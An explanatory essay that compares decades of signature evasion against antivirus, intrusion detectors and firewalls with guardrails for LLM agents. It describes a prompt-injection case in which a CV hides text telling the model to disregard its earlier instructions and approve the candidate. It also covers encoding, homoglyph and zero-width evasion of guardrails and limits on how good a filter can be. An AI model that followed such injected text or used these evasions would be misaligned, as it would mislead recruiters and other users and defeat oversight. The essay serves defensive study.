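# What decades of signature evasion against firewalls and antivirus predict for agent guardrails

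## What do security filters and agent guardrails have in common?

A security filter is a program that inspects what enters a computer system and decides whether to let it through. Since the late 1980s, filters have relied heavily on signatures, fixed patterns that mark known attacks. Attackers have responded with evasion, which means changing an attack so that it no longer matches the signature but still works. Attackers and defenders have long competed in this way over antivirus scanners, network intrusion detectors and web application firewalls, and both have documented much of it.

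Guardrails are a newer kind of filter that does a similar job for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A guardrail checks what enters or leaves the model, and is usually a trained model itself. A successful attack is more serious when the language model works as an agent, because it can then take actions as well as produce text, using tools such as email, a browser or a command line. Some of the experience gained from decades of using the older filters may apply to guardrails, which are only a few years old.

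### The older filters

Before a downloaded game runs, an antivirus scanner searches the file for viruses, programs that copy themselves into other programs. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution*, calls the first scanners "glorified string-searching programs". Early viruses spread identical copies of themselves, so a researcher could pick a sequence of machine instructions that was unique to the virus and present in every copy, and use it as the virus's signature. The scanner compared the contents of each program on the computer with the whole list of signatures.

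This worked well but was slow on the machines of the time, so scanner makers looked for shortcuts. Most viruses sat at the beginning or end of the program they infected, and almost all were smaller than 4 kilobytes, so a scanner could catch the vast majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each file. The shortcut depended on where virus writers usually put their code, and they could put it elsewhere.

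A network intrusion detector watches the traffic between computers instead of the files on one of them. Some products only alert an administrator to an attack, while others also try to stop it, for instance by cutting the connection. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) gives the example of an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named "freepics.exe", both typical of a known piece of malware. A detector that uses this file name as a signature raises an alarm, but if the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe", the signature no longer matches.

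A detector of this sort is also limited because it only passively monitors traffic. In *Insertion, Evasion and Denial of Service* (1998), Ptacek and Newsham argued that the traffic alone does not contain enough information to predict what the receiving computer will do with it.

A web application firewall (WAF) inspects requests to a website before they reach the application that runs it. In an online shop's search box, for example, an attacker might type part of a database command instead of a product name. If the shop's software inserts that text into a command of its own, the database may run it. This attack is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language of many databases, and a WAF tries to detect it by looking for text that resembles such commands. OWASP's *ModSecurity WAF*, a guide from a non-profit software security group, describes a widely used open-source WAF. ModSecurity runs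 in front of the web application or inside the web server, and its rules can block or redirect requests. It also scans outgoing traffic.

### The guardrail and the hidden line in a CV

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a hypothetical attack on a language model used in recruitment. The system tells the model to score whether a CV meets the requirements of a job, then gives it the candidate's CV. The candidate has added hidden text telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. A human reader wouldn't see this text, but the model receives it in the same stream as the recruiter's instruction and may follow it instead. The hidden text is a prompt injection, meaning text in material a model reads that the model follows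 as if it were an instruction from its user or developer.

Some job candidates do hide text meant for AI in their applications. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) reports that Louis Taylor, a recruiter in Britain, found a line addressed to ChatGPT at the bottom of an application for an engineering job. The line was white text on a white background, and Taylor noticed it only after turning all the text black.

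*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such text in 196,682 real CVs from the recruiting-software company hireEZ. Its detector flagged 2,030, about 1%. More than 90% of those contained only hidden keywords, such as lists of skills, and the study's percentages imply that roughly 140 contained an instruction to the model. The keyword trick predates language-model screening and appears in CVs from 2019, when it targeted ordinary keyword-matching software. In one of the study's two collections, the share of CVs with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and was back at 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

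These figures are all counts of attempts. Kingery (2026) reports in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* that the team chose for ethical reasons not to test whether the hidden text changed any hiring result, and that some applicants may have used a template without knowing what it contained.

A guardrail for the recruiter's system would stand between the CV and the model. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that Meta uses in its own products and services, and calls it a "final layer of defense" for agents. Its three main parts are PromptGuard 2, a trained model that looks for attacks in incoming text; Agent Alignment Checks, which inspects the agent's written reasoning for signs that something has diverted it from its task; and CodeShield, which examines the code an agent produces. Developers can add their own scanners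 by writing either a prompt for a language model or a regular expression, which is a search pattern for text. Scanning with regular expressions is similar to the string search of the first antivirus programs.

### One structure

In all four cases, a filter *F* inspects an input *x*, and an interpreter *I*, the program or processor behind the filter, acts on *x*.

| Filter *F* | Input *x* | Interpreter *I* | Example of harm |
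|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus scanner | A program file | The computer's processor | A virus spreads to other programs |
| Network intrusion detector | Network traffic | The receiving computer | A malicious attachment runs |
| Web application firewall | A web request | The web application and its database | The database hands over customer records |
| Agent guardrail | Text, such as a CV | The language model | An unqualified candidate gets an interview |

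*F* either passes *x* or flags it, and *I*, if it receives *x*, either does harm or does not. A detector that only raises alarms also fits this description if silence counts as passing. *F* can make two kinds of error. In a missed attack, *F* passes *x* and *I* does harm. In a false alarm, *F* flags an *x* that would have led to no harm. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that *F* flags. Scarfone and Mell write that no detector can eliminate both errors and that reducing one usually increases the other.

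In the CV study, Zhang and colleagues ran three existing detectors on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which had confirmed hidden text. PromptArmor found 7 of the 100 and PromptGuard found 5. DataSentinel found 87, but it also flagged more than 9,000 of the 9,900 clean CVs, so a recruiter would have learned almost nothing from its alarms. These false alarms are harder to excuse than the misses by PromptArmor and PromptGuard, because those two were designed to find instructions and most of the hidden text in CVs is keywords.

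To evade *F*, an attacker starts with an *x* that *F* flags and looks for a changed version, *x′*, that *F* passes and that still causes *I* to do harm. Both conditions matter because a randomly scrambled virus would get past a scanner but would probably crash instead of spreading.

Attackers make three kinds of changes, which a harmless message can illustrate. Suppose a filter blocks every note that contains the words "lunch is at noon".

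- **Encoding** writes the same words in other symbols, as when the sender puts "lunch is at noon" into Morse code for a friend who knows Morse.
- **Paraphrase** keeps the meaning and changes the words, so that the note reads "we eat at twelve".
- **Fragmentation** splits the message, with "lunch is" on one note and "at noon" on the next.

The filter never finds its phrase because it compares strings of letters, whereas the friend works out the meaning and turns up for lunch every time. Scarfone and Mell conclude that evading an intrusion detector will generally fail if the detector interprets activity the same way its target would. This standard is demanding because *F* needs a good deal of information about how *I* works.

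### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Guardrails also face jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, which the programmer Simon Willison named by analogy with SQL injection. Willison (2024) objected to this confusion in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins a trusted prompt from its developer to untrusted text from somewhere else. A jailbreak is an attempt to get around the safety measures built into the model itself.

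Jailbreaks and prompt injections require a guardrail to check for different things. Detecting a jailbreak means judging whether the model should help with the request at all. In a prompt injection, the request itself may be ordinary. "Approve this CV for interview" is a legitimate instruction from the recruiter but an attack when the candidate writes it, so the guardrail requires information about the source of the text as well as its wording. A good result against one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence of how well a guardrail handles the other.

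Makers nevertheless offer single products that cover both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Meta designed PromptGuard 2 to detect both, according to The Hacker News' *Meta launches LlamaFirewall framework* (2025). Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, lists both among the threats covered on its product page, *AI Security for Apps*. Microsoft's Prompt Shields checks user input and the documents the model reads for attacks, according to Agent Security Index's product directory, *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*.

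### From string search to guardrail products

The first antivirus products appeared in 1987. Nachenberg counted more than 10,000 DOS viruses by November 1996. Some encrypted their own code, so scanners let suspect programs decrypt themselves inside a simulated computer. Network intrusion detectors were on sale by about 1996, and SQL injection also dates from the 1990s. ModSecurity, a web application firewall, was first released in November 2002. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, then became rare because of better defaults and better ways of building websites.

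Prompt injection got its name in 2022, and guardrails soon followed. *AgentWall* (2026), a paper on a safety layer for agents that run on a user's own computer, cites NeMo Guardrails (2023) and GuardAgent (2024) among its predecessors. Meta released LlamaFirewall in April 2025.

In March 2026, Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) announced a guardrail that works as part of the company's WAF. It checks each prompt for signs of injection and attaches the result to the request, and the customer's ordinary firewall rules then determine whether to block it. Like an ordinary firewall, it can raise false alarms. When the software cannot identify which part of a web request is the prompt, it inspects the whole request and can mistake a customer's name in an unrelated field for an attack. By 20 November 2026, Agent Security Index listed 17 guardrail products, including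 ones from Akamai, Cloudflare and F5, which also make WAFs.

Agent guardrails occupy the same position as the older filters, and some of the same companies sell them, but their history may differ. The processor behind an antivirus scanner follows fixed rules, which the scanner's maker can look up and imitate, but nobody has such rules for a language model. David C considers even the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because a database can keep instructions apart from data and a language model cannot. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) describes the guardrail's task as preserving the authority of the intended instructions while the material being processed can influence the processing itself. No antivirus scanner or WAF had quite that job. On the other hand, a guardrail that is itself a language model may recognise "we eat at twelve" as a message about lunch, which no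 list of strings could do.

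## How good can a filter be?

A perfect filter would flag every input that leads to harm and pass every other input. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), Fred Cohen proved that no such filter can exist for viruses. Other researchers have since proved limits for narrower versions of the problem and for filters that guard language models. An imperfect filter can still be useful, but how useful depends heavily on how rare attacks are and how often an attacker can try again.

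### Cohen's proof

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, counts a program as a virus if it can copy itself into others, even if it alters the copies or does no damage. The proof assumes that someone has written a perfect virus detector, *D*, and derives a contradiction:

1. *D* can examine any program and always finishes. It labels the program "virus" if the program infects others and "clean" if it does not.
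2. *D* is itself a program, so a programmer can build it into another one. Let *P* be a program that runs *D* on *P*'s own code. If the label is "clean", *P* infects other programs. If the label is "virus", *P* does nothing.
3. Suppose *D* labels *P* "virus". Then *P* infects nothing, so it is clean and the label is wrong.
4. Suppose *D* labels *P* "clean". Then *P* infects other programs, so it is a virus and the label is wrong again.

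Both possible labels are wrong, so *D* is not perfect. The argument doesn't depend on how *D* works, so no detector can be perfect. Similarly, you can't correctly predict whether a friend will come to lunch if the friend hears your prediction first and always does the opposite.

The proof also limits detectors that watch what a program does instead of reading its code. Cohen's example is a compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run. A compiler that produces a new version of itself counts as a virus under the definition, but it does this only when given particular source code. To predict the infection, a detector would have to recognise that source code by its appearance, which is the original problem.

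*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) reaches the same conclusion without building *P* around *D*, a step that can make the earlier proof look like a trick. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. If we take a program that does not infect files and add an instruction at the end to infect one, the combined program is a virus only if the original program finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore also solve Turing's problem. Similar arguments apply to almost any question about what a program will do, a result known as Rice's theorem.

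Cohen also observed that a defender can design a scheme to detect any particular virus, and an attacker can design a virus to get around any particular scheme. In one example, the virus marks infected programs with the first line "1234567". A detector can search for that line, but the attacker can then change it to "123456". Juan Tapiador notes in *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) that Cohen was describing signatures without using the word. The first antivirus products appeared three years later.

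### Harder viruses and easier problems

*An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) describes a virus for which no error-free detector can exist, even if researchers have a sample and have analysed it completely. Cohen's proof had shown only that every detector gets some virus wrong, which left open whether researchers with a copy of that virus could write another detector for it.

Each copy of the virus contains a small component and spreads only if that component returns "false". When the virus spreads, it fills the new copy's component with a random program. Any detector is also a program, so for every detector there is a possible copy that contains it. That copy runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector classifies it as harmless, so the detector is always wrong about that copy, as in Cohen's proof.

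Chess and White then loosened the definition of detection to let a detector for this virus also flag programs infected with other viruses. No detector meets this definition either, because the program it wrongly flags isn't infected with any virus.

Real scanners have a narrower task, since they mostly look for known viruses of bounded length. This is easy if the virus contains a fixed signature, because a standard search method never needs more steps than the combined length of the program and the signature. The task becomes much harder if the virus can mutate. The computer scientist Spinellis proved in the early 2000s that reliably identifying a mutating virus of bounded length is NP-complete. No one knows a fast method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one such problem would provide a fast method for all of them.

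The proof uses a virus that carries a logical formula with *N* true-or-false variables. Each new generation tries the next combination of values and records whether any combination so far has made the formula true. A detector that could reliably tell whether a program with a positive record descends from the original virus would also determine whether any combination makes the formula true, which is a well-known NP-complete problem. Spinellis's example has six variables and so 64 combinations. Each extra variable doubles the number, and 100 variables give more than 10³⁰.

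Spinellis pointed out, however, that a scanner could easily avoid this problem by flagging every program with the general form of this virus, whatever values it contained. The scanner would be fast and catch every copy. It would also raise some false alarms, but only on programs that hardly anyone would ever have.

Chess and White expected their result to have little immediate effect for much the same reason. Scanners already give false alarms on an enormous number of possible files, and nobody minds because those files have never been on anyone's computer. Users need a scanner that catches the working copies of a virus and flags very few of the innocent programs they run.

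Evans lists other gaps in the impossibility result. It assumes unlimited memory, but a real computer has a finite number of possible states. A detector could in principle run a program until it either finished or repeated a state. This is hopeless in practice, since even 16 kilobytes of memory have 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number more than 39,000 digits long. More importantly, the theorem guarantees only that a detector will be wrong about some program, so it may still be right nearly all the time. A defender can also change a suspicious program instead of judging it, for example by redirecting everything it writes to a temporary copy of the files.

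A filter that is wrong about one input in a billion would be excellent if inputs arrived at random, but it is less useful against attackers, because they search for the inputs it gets wrong. Cohen was willing to accept missed viruses and false alarms if a detector caught a large number of viruses. He also warned that attackers who know a detector's alarm threshold can write a virus that stays below it.

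### Limits on filters for language models

Language models read and write programs, so a guardrail that must judge code by what it does faces the same problem as antivirus software. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to this case in *LLM Censorship* (2023) and concluded that no filter can reliably determine, for every program, whether it is permissible. They acknowledged that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but pointed to malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

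Glukhov and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, a filter that judges a model's outputs of limited length by their meaning must permit either every output or none if it accounts for the possibility of a secret code. Suppose two friends have agreed that "nice weather today" stands for "lunch is at noon". A filter that has to stop all news of lunch must block the remark about the weather, but it has no information about the agreement. The friends could have chosen any other sentence, so every harmless sentence might carry the forbidden message.

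The proof assumes that the model can follow instructions to rewrite its output by any reversible rule. In 2023, models often made mistakes when doing this, although Glukhov and colleagues expected models that could run code to do better. Agents now commonly have tools for running code, so the assumption is closer to true for them.

The proof also assumes that the filter does not know which rules the reader can reverse. This assumption is less likely to hold, because the model usually has to learn the rule from the user's prompt, and a filter that reads the prompt and the output together may find it there. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover such filters. It also does not cover filters that examine the model's internal workings.

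The result applies most directly to jailbreaks, where the person who asks for the forbidden text also reads it. When an agent acts through a tool, another program carries out the action, and that program can use disguised text only if it can decode it. An email program can't decode the friends' code, so the command to send an email must reach it in the usual format, which a filter can inspect. The message inside the email could still be in code.

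Another theorem concerns the gap in computing power between a guardrail and the model it protects. The guardrail has to be smaller and quicker, as Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that there is a model, and a way of generating prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell those prompts from harmless ones.

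The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers introduced in the 1990s. A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to open. In the best-known design, opening it means squaring a number *r* again and again, *t* times in all, and keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n*:

*r* → *r*² → *r*⁴ → *r*⁸ → … (mod *n*)

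Each step needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't make the work faster. The puzzle's creator knows the two prime numbers whose product is *n* and can use them to take a shortcut. In the theorem, the model has time for all *t* steps but the filter does not, so the filter cannot read the message or even detect that there is one.

The theorem has four main assumptions, and some are more realistic than others.

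| Assumption | How far it holds in practice |
|---|---|
| The filter uses much less computation than the model | Usually true, because a large filter adds cost and delay |
| The filter cannot see the model's internal workings | True of many guardrails from outside companies, but a model's own developer can look inside |
| Time-lock puzzles exist | Unproved, but a standard assumption in cryptography |
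| The model recognises the puzzles and opens them | True of a model designed for the proof, but not established for ordinary models |

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), a later version of the work by Ball and colleagues, illustrates the difference in size with Llama Guard 4, a guardrail model from Meta. Llama Guard 4 has around 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and GPT-5 and Gemini are significantly larger. The later version also assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Theorists have been trying to prove that they exist since the 1970s, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the quest for unbreakable encryption* (2023). Even so, the cryptographic assumptions are more likely to hold than the one about the model.

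Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that an outside filter should work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This is a good answer to anyone who promises a universal filter, but a company guarding one model needs to know how that model behaves. The gap in computing power still matters in practice. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers inspired by the theorem used it to get past the filters of several commercial chatbots.

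Ball and colleagues proved a similar result for filters that check a model's output. Even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail if the harm lies in consequences that take even more computing power to work out. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the business exclude certain clients.

They conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. The theorems don't fully support this, because they concern the worst case. A filter that uses less compute will fail on some prompts for some models, but the theorems don't estimate how often it will fail on the attacks people actually send.

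### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a filter that is right 99% of the time can produce alarms that are nearly all false. Suppose a guardrail checks 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks. If it catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless inputs, it raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, a rule for working out probabilities from evidence. If *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks that the filter catches and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

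share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When attacks are rare, *p* is tiny and 1 − *p* is almost 1, so the result depends mainly on *f*. In the table, the catch rate stays at 99% and only the false alarm rate changes.

| False alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
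| 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99 | about 10 | 91% |

Catching more attacks makes much less difference. With a false alarm rate of 1%, a filter that caught all 100 attacks would add just one true alarm to the day's total.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this argument to network and computer security. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring the base rate, or how common the thing it tests for is. Axelsson's example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

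Axelsson imagined a small computer installation with 100,000 events a day, two of which were intrusions. Even a detector that caught both intrusions would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real. The best signature-based detector in a US military evaluation came close to the required performance, but several other systems had false alarm rates between 10 and 1,000 times too high.

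These numbers matter because people stop responding to unreliable alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff react, but research on operators of power stations and other industrial plants suggested that most would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. Security specialists have long known that the best time for a burglar to get around an electronic alarm is during a building's normal hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

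Users get tired of false alarms even when a guardrail blocks inputs automatically. At a 1% false alarm rate, the guardrail in the example wrongly blocks 9,999 inputs a day. The problem is worse for agents because one task can involve many inputs, such as emails, web pages and command output. If an agent reads 50 harmless inputs in a task and false alarms occur independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, it falls to about 0.5%.

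The base rate also depends on where the guardrail is used. In the CV study by Zhang and colleagues, about 1% of CVs contained hidden text. If a filter looked for hidden text with a 99% catch rate and a 1% false alarm rate, half of its alarms would be real. But only about 140 of the 196,682 CVs contained an instruction to the model. If the same filter looked only for those, about 7% of its alarms would be real.

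Fewer false alarms usually mean more missed attacks. Axelsson explains that a more general signature catches more variations of an attack but also matches more harmless activity. WAF operators face this trade-off when they set the strictness of their rules.

### Persistent attackers

A missed attack may be all an attacker needs, and a failed attempt often costs very little. If a filter misses a share *m* of attacks and an attacker makes *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is:

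1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If a filter misses 1% of attacks, a single attempt has a 1% chance of getting through. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt and 95% at the 299th. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% reduces the chance after 100 attempts to about 10%, but after 1,000 attempts it is again 63%. The 1% miss rate is an assumption, and real rates can be far higher, as they were for all three detectors in the CV study.

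But real attempts are not independent. If an attacker sends the same input 100 times to a filter that always treats it the same way, every attempt has the same result, so the chance of success stays at 1%. Small variations on one attack are also likely to succeed or fail together, since a filter that recognises one will often recognise the others. Axelsson notes that some types of intrusion are harder to detect than others, which has a similar effect. Suppose a filter catches every attack from half of all attackers and misses 2% of the attacks from the other half. The average miss rate is still 1%, but the average chance of success after 100 attempts falls from 63% to 43%.

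The 63% figure is too high for an attacker who merely repeats the same idea, but it is probably too low for one who can see which attempts fail and change the next one. If the miss rate starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is more than 99%. Attackers can sometimes do this learning in private. Axelsson pointed out that the makers of commercial intrusion detectors cannot keep their signatures secret from would-be intruders, who will vary their techniques to avoid them.

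Defenders can learn from failed attempts too. At a constant miss rate of 1%, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average to succeed, and sets off about 99 alarms along the way. If the defender notices the early alarms and blocks the attacker's account, the attacker can't use it to make further attempts. Whether anyone notices depends on the false alarm rate. In the example of 1,000,000 inputs a day, a 1% rate would mix those 99 alarms with nearly 10,000 false ones, while at 0.01% they would make up about half of the day's total.

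## What happened when attackers encoded what the filter was looking for?

Encoding defeated the first antivirus scanners, and for several years virus writers responded to each improvement in scanning by disguising their code better. Scanner makers largely solved the problem in the mid-1990s by letting a suspect program decode itself and then searching the result. Makers of agent guardrails have also started to decode text before inspecting it, but a language model can read more encodings than anyone has listed. It can also act on an encoded message without writing out the decoded text.

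### Encrypted viruses

Nachenberg explains that an encrypted virus consists of a body, which does the infecting, and a short decryption routine, or decryptor. When someone starts an infected program, the decryptor runs first, decrypts the body in memory and passes control to it. Most of these viruses use a new key for each copy, so the encrypted body looks different every time and a signature taken from the body doesn't match.

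The lunch message can be hidden in the same way. One day the sender writes "Shift each letter back by one: mvodi jt bu oppo", and the next day "Shift each letter back by two: nwpej ku cv pqqp". A filter that searches for "lunch is at noon" misses both notes. But both contain "Shift each letter back by", which the sender can't scramble because the friend needs to read it. Similarly, a virus's decryptor has to stay readable so the processor can run it, so scanner makers took their signatures from the decryptor.

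Searching for the decryptor's signature caught most encrypted viruses, but decryptors were small, often with only 10 to 15 distinctive bytes. A signature that short is more likely to appear by chance in an innocent program or to match the wrong virus. Scanner makers therefore added a second check, called x-raying. When a scanner found a likely decryptor, it tried several simple decryption methods on the code that followed and looked for a known virus body. This often worked because most virus writers used weak encryption.

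Virus writers then began to vary the decryptor. *Hunting For Metamorphic*, a white paper by Ször and Ferrie of the antivirus company Symantec, reports that the Windows virus Win95/Memorial could build 96 different decryptors. A scanner could in principle have carried a signature for each one, but most products decrypted the virus's body instead. Some products that Ször and Ferrie tested still missed some copies, because finding every form of the decryptor took careful manual analysis.

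A polymorphic virus goes further and writes a new decryptor for every copy, while the decrypted body stays the same. Its mutation engine builds each decryptor from a different sequence of instructions that does the same job. Nachenberg reports that the more complex engines could generate "billions of billions of billions" of decryptors, far too many for a list of signatures.

At first, antivirus companies wrote a separate detection program for each engine to look for the general type of code that engine produced. Each program took a trained researcher a lot of work and often slowed the scanner down. The programs also raised false alarms because some engines' decryptors were hard to tell from ordinary software.

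### Why missing 10% was enough

One early mutation engine was the Dark Avenger Mutation Engine, or MtE. Vesselin Bontchev, an antivirus researcher at the University of Hamburg, tested scanners on files infected with MtE viruses. Most scanners missed some of the files, occasionally as many as 10%. Ször and Ferrie point out that with a 10% miss rate, every program on a computer can eventually become infected without the scanner detecting any of them.

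Suppose a computer has 100 programs, all infected, and the scanner misses 10% of copies. The user replaces the 90 programs that it flags with clean backups. The 10 missed copies then infect those 90 programs again, using new decryptors, and the scanner misses 9 of the new copies. The computer now has 19 infections that the scanner cannot see. If the user keeps scanning and restoring, and the virus leaves already infected programs alone, the share of programs with an undetected infection after *n* rounds is:

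1 − 0.9ⁿ

That is 65% after 10 rounds and 90% after 22. The same formula applies to an attacker who makes repeated independent attempts, except that here the virus makes the attempts and the user's repairs give it new ones. The scanner flags 90 programs in the first round, 81 in the second and 73 in the third, so the user might well think the problem is going away.

Bontchev also warned against trusting a scanner that passed such a test. In November 1992, a user of an internet discussion group asked how he could know that his scanner, which had found every MtE sample he tried, would find every possible one. Bontchev answered that tests could only prove a scanner unreliable. Stolz (1992) replied that a proof of reliability was probably possible, though difficult. A researcher could take the engine apart, work out every decryptor it could produce, and design a detector that provably caught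 them all. This requires having the engine, a finite program that travels with the virus. A guardrail maker has no such program to take apart, because the people who disguise prompts can invent new methods whenever they like.

### Generic decryption

By 1997 several antivirus companies had adopted a method called generic decryption, which made it unnecessary to recognise the decryptor at all. Nachenberg describes how it works:

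1. The scanner loads the suspect program into an emulator, a simulated computer in which the program can't harm the real one.
2. The emulator starts running the program from its first instruction. If the program is infected, this usually leads straight to the decryptor, which restores the virus's body in the simulated memory.
3. At regular intervals, the scanner searches the parts of memory that the program has changed for the signatures of known virus bodies.
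4. A control module stops the emulator when the scanner finds a virus, or when the program has run for long enough without one appearing.

The method works because a polymorphic virus has to decrypt its body to spread. A virus that stayed encrypted would escape the scanner but be harmless. The strength of the encryption doesn't matter, because the virus carries everything needed to undo it. In the terms used earlier, the filter *F* runs its own copy of the interpreter *I* and inspects what *I* would have received. The scanner also sees the whole body instead of a few bytes of decryptor, so it raises fewer false alarms and can identify the exact strain.

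Virus writers often spent weeks or months on a mutation engine, but Nachenberg says that generic decryption let researchers add detection for the resulting viruses in minutes or hours. A few years later, Ször and Ferrie wrote that most polymorphic viruses were "considered boring". They were more worried about metamorphic viruses, which rewrite their whole body and so never reveal a constant one.

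The main drawback was the time it took. Most programs are clean, so the scanner needs a rule for when to stop. Nachenberg estimated that running each program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but no user would wait that long. Stopping after 15 instructions would be fast, but a virus could outlast the emulator by starting with instructions that do nothing. Win95/Bistro, a virus from October 2000, could run through millions of idle steps before its real code began. Turing's proof from the 1930s implies that no rule can be right for every program, and each antivirus company settled on its own compromise.

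An emulator also has to behave like the real machine. Nachenberg gives the example of a virus written for an older processor, the 80286. Its decryptor might fail in an emulator of the newer 80486, but the virus could still spread on older computers. A scanner that emulated every type of processor in turn would be too slow to use.

Scanners varied widely in how well they detected polymorphic viruses. Virus Bulletin's *Faster, Stronger, Swifter* (1997) reports a test of 21 scanners on 11,000 samples. Five caught every sample, while Microsoft's scored 7.8%. Two of those five took less than four minutes to check a hard disk of 5,500 clean files, and the slowest took 55 minutes on its first run. Emulation was only part of a scanner's work, so these times don't directly measure how long it took, but they show that thorough detection could be fast.

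Windows now applies the same idea to scripts, which are programs that a scripting engine reads as text and runs. Microsoft's documentation explains that however many layers attackers use to disguise a script, the engine must eventually receive plain code, and that this is the moment to ask the antivirus software for a scan. The Windows feature for requesting that scan is called the Antimalware Scan Interface. *Defensive Technology* (2024), an article about the interface, says that security software otherwise tends to look either too early, while the script is still disguised, or at such a low level of the system that it lacks context.

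A filter that does its own decoding has to decode everything the interpreter can. Virus Bulletin's *MIME tricks beat email virus scanners* (2006) describes a test of a small selection of email virus scanners, using a harmless test file encoded in an unusual way. Only two recognised the file. Another reported that it couldn't scan the message, and the rest let it through, although Microsoft Outlook and many other email programs would have decoded the file correctly. It was unclear whether the trick would work with real malware.

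### Altered and invisible characters

Language models tolerate much more variation in text than email programs do. They can process many languages and encodings, and can often interpret words with altered characters. Unicode, the standard computers use to store text, gives each character its own number. Some characters, called homoglyphs, look alike but have different numbers, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". Others, called zero-width characters, take up no space on the screen. If someone replaces the "a" in "lunch is at noon" with the Cyrillic one, a person sees no difference, but a filter that searches for the original string no longer finds it.

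Trained guardrails can also fail on text that differs from their training data, even though they don't compare strings. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) found that changing characters could defeat several prominent guardrail products.

The usual defence is normalisation, which means rewriting input into one standard form before inspecting it and passing it on. *Data interference* (2025) summarises the four standard forms that Unicode defines. Two only unify different ways of storing the same character, such as an accented letter stored as one unit or as a letter plus an accent. The other two also replace variants, such as the extra-wide Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting, with the ordinary character. None of the four turns a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because Unicode treats them as separate letters. The detector of AI-written text in *DeBERTa-ConPara*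 (2026) therefore adds its own table of look-alike characters.

In the same work, an earlier version of the detector normalised both its training texts and the texts it judged. Normalising the training texts was a mistake because it removed disguised examples that the detector could have learned from. The later version trains on raw text and normalises only the texts it judges.

In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) measured how much normalisation helps against prompt injection. They built a collection of 6,200 web pages in the style of social media, some with instructions hidden in one of five places, and had language models answer questions using the pages. The table gives the attack success rate, here the share of questions on which the model followed the hidden instruction.

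| Where the instruction was hidden | No defence | Normalisation | Removing hidden web content | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 7.8% | 23.0% | 4.2% |
| Hidden parts of the page | 34.0% | 33.1% | 12.3% | 5.0% |
| Text placed off the screen | 30.1% | 29.3% | 9.8% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 27.0% | 11.1% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.4% | 9.3% | 5.1% |

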